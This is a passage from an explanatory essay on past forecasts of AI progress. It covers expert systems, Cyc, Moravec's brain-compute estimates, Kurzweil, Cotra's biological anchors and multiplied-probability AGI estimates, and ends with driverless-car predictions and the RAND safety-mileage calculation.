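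New products kept making old rules obsolete, so XCON could never be finished. In a large rule base, it is also hard to tell what a new rule will do without checking it against the others. MYCIN's builders had met this problem on a smaller scale. Their program ignored any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less. Two rules worth 0.1 each combine to 0.19, so they had no effect, but adding a third would raise the certainty above 0.2. Someone extrapolating from XCON's first few years would have correctly predicted its usefulness but not its cost.

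### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation Computer project in April 1982, with a ten-year schedule and a new institute, ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Earlier generations of computers had used valves, transistors and integrated circuits. The fifth was meant to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once, and to converse, translate and interpret pictures. Early reports mentioned about $450 million of government money, with more to come from industry.

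The 1981 planning report set some specific targets. The machine was to make 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. A translation system was to have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and be 90% accurate, with people handling the remaining 10%. Bar-Hillel had explained twenty years earlier why most of the work in translation lies in that remaining 10%.

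In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth. They warned that Japan could dominate the computer industry by building machines to process it, and that the United States needed a national effort of its own. They conceded that Japan might achieve only part of its plan, but thought that partial success, if well engineered, could be enough to capture the market. This made the forecast hard to refute on technical grounds, though its commercial claim could be checked.

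The project ended with a conference in June 1992, after the ministry had spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the time. ICOT reported that its prototypes made over 100 million inferences per second, which met the lower end of the speed target. The project did not produce the planned machines that could converse or interpret pictures. Companies showed little interest in the special hardware because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. The ministry offered the software to anyone for free. Japan did not come to dominate computing through knowledge processing.

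Meeting the speed target didn't bring the other abilities because the machines lacked knowledge. A faster machine applies its rules sooner, but somebody still has to write them. It is strange that Feigenbaum overlooked this, since he had long taught that a program's power comes more from its knowledge than from its reasoning.

The warning still helped prompt American companies to pool research money in MCC, a consortium in Austin, Texas, partly to compete with Japan. In 1984 MCC hired Douglas Lenat, who thought the way to overcome the knowledge bottleneck was to give programs far more knowledge.

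### Cyc and the plan to write down common sense

Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed badly just outside their subject. Lenat liked to tell people about a program that had diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles (Stanford Magazine, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, 2023). *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) proposed to fix this brittleness by giving a computer the general knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out.

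The Cyc team would work through a one-volume encyclopedia, entering both what each article stated and what its writer assumed readers already knew. They also worked on pairs of sentences such as "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes that Wellington was alive and had heard the news. To justify those assumptions, the team had to record that people publicize what happens to the famous, that bitter enemies take an interest in each other, and eventually why people pass on news at all.

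Lenat and colleagues gave unusually clear forecasts. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, mostly a paragraph long. At a paragraph a day, entering them would take about 150 person-years, and they hoped to nearly finish within about a decade. At the time, each article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. That guess is an especially favourable form of the smoothness assumption, because it has the work per article falling by a factor of several hundred. To their credit, they said what they would measure and admitted that the rate might not fall.

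Accounts of the estimate Lenat made the following year all give 250,000 rules but differ on the labour required. The IT History Society gives 350 person-years, while others give at least 1,000 and probably twice that. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn mostly by reading. Lenat (1995) gives the mid-1990s as the planned date for this change. By then Cyc had about a million assertions, including "You have to be awake to eat."

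| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 250,000 rules | about 24 million rules and assertions by 2017 |
| Labour | 150 person-years of data entry (1985); 350 or at least 1,000 in all (1986) | about 2,000 person-years by 2017 |
| Duration | roughly a decade | still unfinished after 40 years |
| Learning mainly by reading | mid-1990s | no public evidence of it |

The first row compares slightly different things, since assertions are often simpler than rules. But Cyc's store of common sense grew from one million to 24 million entries after its first decade, so it doesn't seem to have been levelling off.

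Cyc became a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) remarked that the project had often seemed as though it might never reach the market. Liu's 2025 retrospective, *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu found that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on ordinary methods that other companies also sold, that academics had trouble using it, and that it never performed on public benchmarks. He concludes that there is no evidence it has general intelligence.

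The AI researcher Ken Forbus thinks more highly of Cyc. In an email quoted in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* (Marcus, 2023), he credits it with showing that symbols and logic can capture "significant portions of commonsense", and considers it the most expressive knowledge base there is. He and Liu can both be right, because Forbus is describing what Cyc can represent and Liu what anyone has shown it can do. But Lenat's forecast was about what Cyc would do, and without public tests, anyone who judges that favourably has to rely mostly on trust.

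Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still promoted the system as the alternative to machine learning, which it described as needing too much data and being unable to explain its results. Lenat had expected a program to need a large foundation of hand-written knowledge before it could learn much from reading. He was right that broad knowledge mattered, but language models acquired it from text without that foundation.

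### What experts can't tell an interviewer

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley, thought that knowledge engineers misunderstood expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of learning a skill, with driving as one of their examples:

1. A *novice* follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An *advanced beginner* also uses cues learned from examples, such as the sound of the engine.
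3. A *competent* driver faces too many cues to attend to, and chooses a goal to decide which ones matter.
4. A *proficient* driver senses at once that the car is entering a bend too fast, then decides whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator.
5. An *expert* slows down without deciding anything.

On this account, experts have stopped using rules. If an interviewer insists on rules, they fall back on the ones they followed as beginners, so a program built from the interview can become competent but never expert. The brothers cited a small experiment as evidence. The chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at a rate of about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although he could hardly have been working through rules or long sequences of moves.

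The experiment suggests that a master can choose good moves quickly without much conscious reasoning, but it doesn't show that a program needs the expert's method to get the expert's results. MYCIN is a problem for the theory because it followed rules, and outside specialists rated it as highly as Stanford's own specialists. The theory is better at explaining why interviews with experts were so slow, and why experts could correct a rule in a particular case when they hadn't managed to state it properly in general.

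The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such know-how passes between people. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new design of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he distinguished three kinds of know-how. The first is know-how that people could state but don't, because they keep it secret or don't realize that it matters. The second is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, which he thought machines could acquire in principle. The third is "collective" knowledge, such as how to ride that bicycle in a particular city's traffic, where customs change and people learn them by taking part. He argued that nobody knew how to build a machine that could learn customs this way.

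### Rules from interviews and rules from examples

An experiment with soybeans had already shown that getting rules out of experts is a separate problem from whether expertise can be mechanized. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky (1980) built two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one by interviewing a plant pathologist and the other by running a learning program on a few hundred diagnosed plants. When the rules were tested on new cases, the correct disease came first about 98% of the time with the learned rules and about 72% with the expert's.

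Both sets consisted of explicit rules, so the knowledge could be written down, but the pathologist wasn't the best source of it. The learning program still relied on the features he had chosen for describing each plant.

Later systems learn many of the features too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or program gets a short description of the patient and has to ask questions and order tests. Experienced doctors got about 20% of a sample of these cases right, while a system built around OpenAI's o3 model got about 80% of the cases right. The comparison is harder on the doctors than MYCIN's was, because they weren't allowed to use reference books or consult colleagues, and rare published cases favour whoever has read the most. But a difference that large is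 hard to explain if diagnosis depends on something machines can't acquire.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel to Collins's lasers. It asks why laboratory procedures have gone wrong, and its questions cover practical know-how that is hard to look up. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 44%. So a model can learn much unwritten craft, probably by combining hints scattered across many texts. The test doesn't show that a model could guide someone through carrying out a procedure, whereas Collins's laboratories had to build a working laser.

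In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins acknowledges startling progress in how machines handle language. He still says that learning from the internet isn't the same as growing up in a society, though he thinks future systems might manage something equivalent. This is a much weaker claim than saying that expertise can't be mechanized.

The failures of expert systems are therefore evidence mainly against interviewing experts and maintaining the resulting rules by hand. Learning from examples avoids the interviews but needs many recorded cases. A large learned model also has no rule to show a doctor who asks for its reasons. MYCIN's builders considered such explanations essential because they thought doctors would not trust a program that couldn't give them.

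## Dating machine intelligence by the computing power of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed slow computers for the difficulties that the knowledge engineers attributed to missing knowledge. He thought AI researchers had spent thirty years trying to get intelligence out of machines with barely the power of an insect's nervous system. If he was right, one could forecast AI by estimating how much computing a brain does and how fast computing is getting cheaper, then finding the year when a machine as powerful as a brain becomes affordable.

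### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Both pick out edges and movement. He reasoned like this:

1. The retina checks about a million points in the image, about ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per check, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
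3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov used, so the chess result would also fit many other estimates.

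The date came from the trend in how much computing power a given sum could buy. That amount had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the late 1990s. Moravec later estimated that a 1999 personal computer had a millionth of the brain's power, a gap of about twenty doublings. Closing that gap would take 20 years at the fastest of these rates, 30 at the middle one and 40 at the slowest. He expected home computers to match the brain before 2030.

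Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, objected that the retina is an unusual piece of tissue. His own rough estimate, based on connections in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times higher. A factor of a hundred is less than seven doublings, so using his estimate moves the date by only about seven to thirteen years.

Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. A graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022, or less than $1,000 at 1998 prices, does roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions a second (100 million MIPS) in his forecast. The card does simple arithmetic in parallel rather than the general-purpose instructions Moravec was counting, but neural networks mostly need simple arithmetic.

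### Would the software follow?

A computer as powerful as a brain is intelligent only if somebody can program it to be, which the calculation tacitly assumes. Moravec (2000) stated this assumption openly in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He treated AI as a matter of steady work, writing that his approach "demands no great theories or insights", because natural intelligence had evolved in small steps and engineers could follow the same route.

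John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, had disagreed long before this. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought existing computers might be enough if people knew how to program them.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned Moravec's evidence because his examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided for needing so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and faster computers would not necessarily help with those.

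Hanson also asked whether AI would arrive sooner if funders fired most researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for full AI in year 20, while ten researchers with far more expensive machines would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thereby conceded that the date depends on how many discoveries remain as well as on hardware, and he had no estimate of that number.

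One of Moravec's own forecasts provides a test of the hidden step. He expected that perhaps by 2010 there would be "universal robots" with lizard-like minds running at 5,000 MIPS, which people could program for almost any simple chore. Computers that fast came early, but the robots had not arrived by 2010. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, mentions 1,100 linked Macintoshes that together did over 10 trillion operations a second, or about 9,000 MIPS each.

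Later events gave more support to his general view. The neural networks that transformed image recognition in 2012 used methods mostly known since the 1980s, and they succeeded because graphics chips and large collections of labelled pictures had become available. New ideas mattered too, especially the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough, but no one has since achieved human-level intelligence on a 1976 computer.

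Moravec's own account shows how his forecast changed:

| When he made it | Operations per second to match the brain | When the computer would exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | in about 20 years, as a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | by about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Mid-1990s | 100 trillion | by about 2030, for $1,000 |

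The early dates depended on somebody paying for a huge project, and nobody did. The later dates needed only the computer industry to continue as before, which partly explains why they held up better. All four dates are for hardware alone. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Readers who treat his hardware date as his date for "human-level AI" leave out about twenty years that he allowed for.

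### Why arithmetic looked harder than seeing

The same comparison between brains and computers lies behind Moravec's paradox. A person doing long multiplication uses billions of neurons that evolved for seeing and moving, and handles about one digit a second. Moravec estimated that a brain rewired as arithmetic circuits would outcalculate early computers a millionfold. A 1-MIPS computer looked as powerful as thousands of clerks only because clerks use their brains so inefficiently for sums. In vision, where evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain's design, the same computer was a thousand times too slow to match even the retina. Researchers who judged their machines by arithmetic or logic thus thought the machines were powerful enough.

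*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives an example of the gap. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

Arvind Narayanan objects to such examples in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, but nobody cites them as a paradox. A proper test would start with a list of tasks drawn up by someone who didn't know how well machines did them.

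Moravec did propose a rough order. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and the peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Hand-eye coordination has come late, as he expected. But language models could hold a fluent conversation, which is a large part of social interaction, while robots were still struggling to fold laundry. Moravec's paradox is therefore not a reliable guide to the order of future achievements.

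### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve

Moravec's forecast required computing to keep getting cheaper for three more decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalized this kind of progress into a law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain, under this law each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Another technology then takes over, as transistors did from valves, and each new curve is steeper than the last, so overall progress stays exponential. Kurzweil traces this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and extends it to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge.

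If growth generally levels off, as Theodore Modis argues, the whole succession should level off too. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100. If $n$ counts the doublings of an exponential with the same starting point, the two curves are

$$E(n) = 2^n \qquad\qquad L(n) = \frac{100}{1 + 99 \times 2^{-n}}$$

The last column below shows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 instead.

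| Doublings | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 929 |

After three doublings, the first two curves differ by about 7%, which is easy to mistake for measurement error. After seven doublings, the difference is obvious, but only because the ceiling is so low. With the higher ceiling, growth would still look almost perfectly exponential.

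So early data can't show whether Kurzweil is right or a ceiling is near. Knowing that a curve will flatten doesn't help much without knowing where, and Modis's own forecast of internet use failed because he put the ceiling too low.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns relies on a succession of technologies. When progress in one technology slows, a defender of the law can always point to the next, but the earlier curves don't guarantee that the next one will arrive in time to continue the trend.

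### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009, so readers can check how well he forecasts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil himself counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and looked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit to judge them. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did the scoring. They found the predictions about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for a ten-year forecast.

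The two scores differ so much partly because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text differently. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* added that readers may disagree about whether "X is Y" means always, usually or at least once. In 2009, "People wear computers" was true of some people but not of most. Kurzweil was sometimes more definite. He wrote that people would dictate most of their text to a computer, and they clearly didn't.

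Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. He noted beforehand that a longer period might either make the underlying trends clearer or give the forecasts more ways to fail. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports considerably worse results, with more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. This does not refute the trend in computing itself, because most of the predictions were about what people would build with cheap computers and whether others would use it, which the price of computing doesn't determine.

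### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but modern AI systems also have to be trained, which takes far more computation than running them for a moment. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations. Moravec's brain-sized computer, at $10^{14}$ operations a second, would have needed about thirty years to do this.

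In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around training. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such a system, so she used several estimates based on biology, which she called anchors:

- *Lifetime.* The operations that a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about $10^{24}$.
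- *Evolution.* The operations that all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, more than $10^{40}$.
- *Genome.* The computing needed to train a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- *Neural network.* The computing needed to train a network about as powerful as a brain. There were three versions, depending on whether the network would have to act for seconds, for much longer or for years before finding out how well it had done.

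Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability distribution. Then she forecast how much effective computing a developer could afford:

$$\text{effective computing} = \text{spending} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Effective computing includes algorithmic efficiency because a method that gets the same result with half the operations has the same effect as doubling the hardware. If effective computing has to grow by a factor of $R$ and grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it takes $\log R / \log g$ years.

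The median date was 2053, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In 2022 Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043.

The choice of anchor affects the forecast less than one might expect. If effective computing grows 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error in the amount of computing required moves the date by less than two years. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are at least sixteen orders of magnitude apart, which is almost thirty years at that growth rate. Alexander observes that the extremes roughly cancelled out, so using only the most plausible anchor would hardly have changed the result. He isn't sure whether this was good design or luck.

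### Yudkowsky's objection, and the input that failed

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), and counted Moravec's forecasts as an earlier use of the same trick. In his view, the brain and a machine work so differently that the brain's computing power is almost no guide to how much a machine needs. He also expected a new kind of AI method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late because, if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first.

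Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that he used the model to set rough limits on the date rather than to pick a year. Alexander replies that no such new method had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had come largely from more computing, as Cotra had assumed. He mentions one break in the trend in 2024, when developers got better results by letting models compute for longer before answering, but he thinks it was too small to count. Even so, he judges Yudkowsky's reasoning for dates before 2050 basically sound, because it covered both the possibility that existing methods would succeed quickly and the possibility that researchers would find a better one.

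The input that failed was algorithmic progress, which Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on than any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, the winning program of 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers can't aim directly at a task that nobody has done yet.

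She and Davidson estimated that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The research group Epoch later put the actual rate for leading AI systems at about 3. Alexander explains the difference by saying that AlexNet's performance had become easy to reach, and that efficiency improves faster on tasks at the edge of what systems can do.

A report card on Davidson's model, which John Crox published in 2025, compared the other inputs with Epoch's data. The forecasts of spending and of operations per dollar were fairly close. Both models left out the fact that developers were also training each system for longer. Altogether, effective computing had grown about 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6. Suppose it has to grow by a factor of a trillion, roughly the distance Alexander describes, and that growth is steady:

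| Growth assumed | Times per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 22 |
| As forecast, but with algorithmic progress of 3 instead of 1.3 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Epoch's figures | 10.7 | 12 |

Cotra's own median was later than this simple version suggests because she expected growth in spending to slow down. Even so, the table shows how one input can account for most of an error. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that this elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and that little work had gone into estimating the number for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra for using single values for such inputs when she could have used ranges. That made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour.

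With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030. Alexander concludes that the original forecast was about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with what people expected in 2026, not with an actual outcome. The inputs can already be checked against what happened, but nobody can check the anchors until somebody has trained transformative AI and found out how much computing it takes.

### Multiplying the obstacles

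Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, listed everything that had to go right for AGI to arrive by 2043, instead of asking when one resource would be sufficient. They entered their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by that year at between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean machines already at work on a large scale.

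They estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, then multiplied:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
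| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest probability, for the step about cost, rests on another estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure, and thought AI might need anywhere from a ten-thousandth of that to ten thousand times as much. They expected computer hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. If Moravec's figure were right, cost would hardly be an obstacle, but even if that step were certain, the product of the probabilities would rise only to 2.5%.

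Long chains of probabilities easily produce small numbers. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The usual objection is that people find it difficult to make that assumption and give numbers closer to the ones they would give for each step separately.

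Suppose there are five steps, and the world is equally likely to be one where AI is easy or one where it is hard. Each step has a 90% chance in the easy world and a 10% chance in the hard one. Someone who doesn't know which world it is will give every step 50%, and multiplying gives $0.5^5$, or about 3%. The true answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 30\%$$

The first success makes it much more likely that the steps are easy, so the later steps should get higher probabilities. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages with even odds at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

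Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they did adjust for earlier successes. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also point out that dependence can lower the odds, since governments are more likely to regulate or go to war over machines that threaten jobs and military power.

That is a fair reply to the general objection, but the objection still applies to particular numbers. By the fifth step, people have machines that learn faster than humans, cost less than $25 an hour and can use cheap robots. Anyone who could make more of these machines would have an enormous market, and the machines could help build the factories, so a 46% chance of producing enough chips and power seems low.

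## Driverless cars

Most of the dates that companies gave for driverless cars have passed, and in some cities anyone with a phone can now order a ride in one. So people can check whether the forecasts failed and how late the cars arrived, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of transformative AI.

### The forecasts and the evidence behind them

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He thinks the idea only began to seem practical with the Urban Challenge of 2007, a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held on the streets of a disused air base. In DARPA's first race, in the Mojave Desert in 2004, the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Six finished the 2007 race,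 which covered about 60 miles of streets with other traffic but no pedestrians or traffic lights.

Google hired several of the leading engineers in 2009. By August 2012 its cars had driven 300,000 miles with a person ready to take over, and Google reported no crashes while the computer was in control. Going from 7 miles to 300,000 in eight years looked like very fast progress.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
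|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | ordinary people could "experience this" within five years | selected Phoenix residents got rides in 2017, with a safety driver on board |
| 2015 | Honda and Toyota | self-driving on highways by 2020 | in 2021 Honda leased out 100 cars that could drive themselves in slow motorway traffic |
| 2016 | Ford | true self-driving by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
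| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in 2025, with staff in the cars |

*Predictions in mobility technology*, a thread on an investors' forum, lists the Google, Honda, Toyota and Ford forecasts. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Brooks noted in 2019 that Urmson was by then talking about introducing them slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years".

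In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) revisits twenty forecasts by major executives that he collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. He says none of them came true on time or has come true since, though he is strict about what counts.

People closer to the work seem to have been more cautious. In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano began betting at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023 (Christiano, 2023, *Self driving car bets*). He made about a dozen such bets, all of which he lost. Takers were easy to find because almost everyone he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said that figure seemed crazy. Neither his acquaintances nor the executives in the table are a random sample, and the executives also had cars and shares to sell.

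### Why good demonstrations said so little

An ordinary mile of driving is fairly easy, and a demonstration consists almost entirely of ordinary miles. The difficulty is in the long tail of rare situations, and a simple example with invented numbers shows how it slows progress down. Suppose a car mishandles:

- 10 situations that each come up every 10,000 miles
- 100 that each come up every 100,000 miles
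- 1,000 that each come up every million miles
- 10,000 that each come up every 10 million miles

Each of the four groups of problems causes one failure per 1,000 miles, so the car fails once every 250 miles. Fixing the ten most common problems eliminates a quarter of the failures. Eliminating the second quarter takes 100 fixes. The third quarter takes 1,000 fixes, each for a situation that a test car meets once in a million miles. After all 1,110 fixes, the car still fails once every 1,000 miles.

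Real engineers do better than this, because they can simulate rare events, and a system that learns from examples may learn to handle many of them at once. But early gains in reliability still come from fixing the most common problems, so extrapolating from those gains underestimates the remaining work. Christiano similarly concludes from his lost bets that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess.

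### 275 million miles without a death

Even a car that is good enough needs a lot of driving to prove it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how much. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on their roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car has a death rate of $\lambda$ per mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, the test must be long enough that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death:

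$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Smith (2018) quotes an illustration from Kalra and Paddock. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

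That requirement assumes no deaths during the test, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. The test also fails most cars that should pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 95% chance of a death before the test ends, and one ten times safer still fails about a quarter of the time.

Showing an improvement takes more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure as 5 billion miles for a car that is 20% better, and objects that RAND used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection matters little here because even the better car would have more than forty deaths over 5 billion miles, enough for the approximation to work fairly well. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the approximation.

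Less serious harm is quicker to measure. Americans suffered 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula driverless cars would need to travel about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their rate was no higher. Google's 300,000 miles in 2012 were on their own too few to rule out an injury rate thirteen times the human one, and a person had been in the car to prevent crashes.

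Forecasters could have done this calculation in 2012. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock don't mention two aerospace papers from almost 25 years earlier. Those papers had shown that nobody can test software long enough to prove the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need.

### Two failures in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it normally would after one, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump and was dangerous here only because of an unusual combination of events. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because the company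 had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many had asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

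Waymo had planned for traffic lights losing power, and its cars handled this well in smaller power cuts, but it hadn't prepared for hundreds of cars needing help at the same time. The RAND calculation treats failures as independent, but cars that run the same software and rely on the same staff can all get stuck at once, which rarely happens to a city's human drivers.

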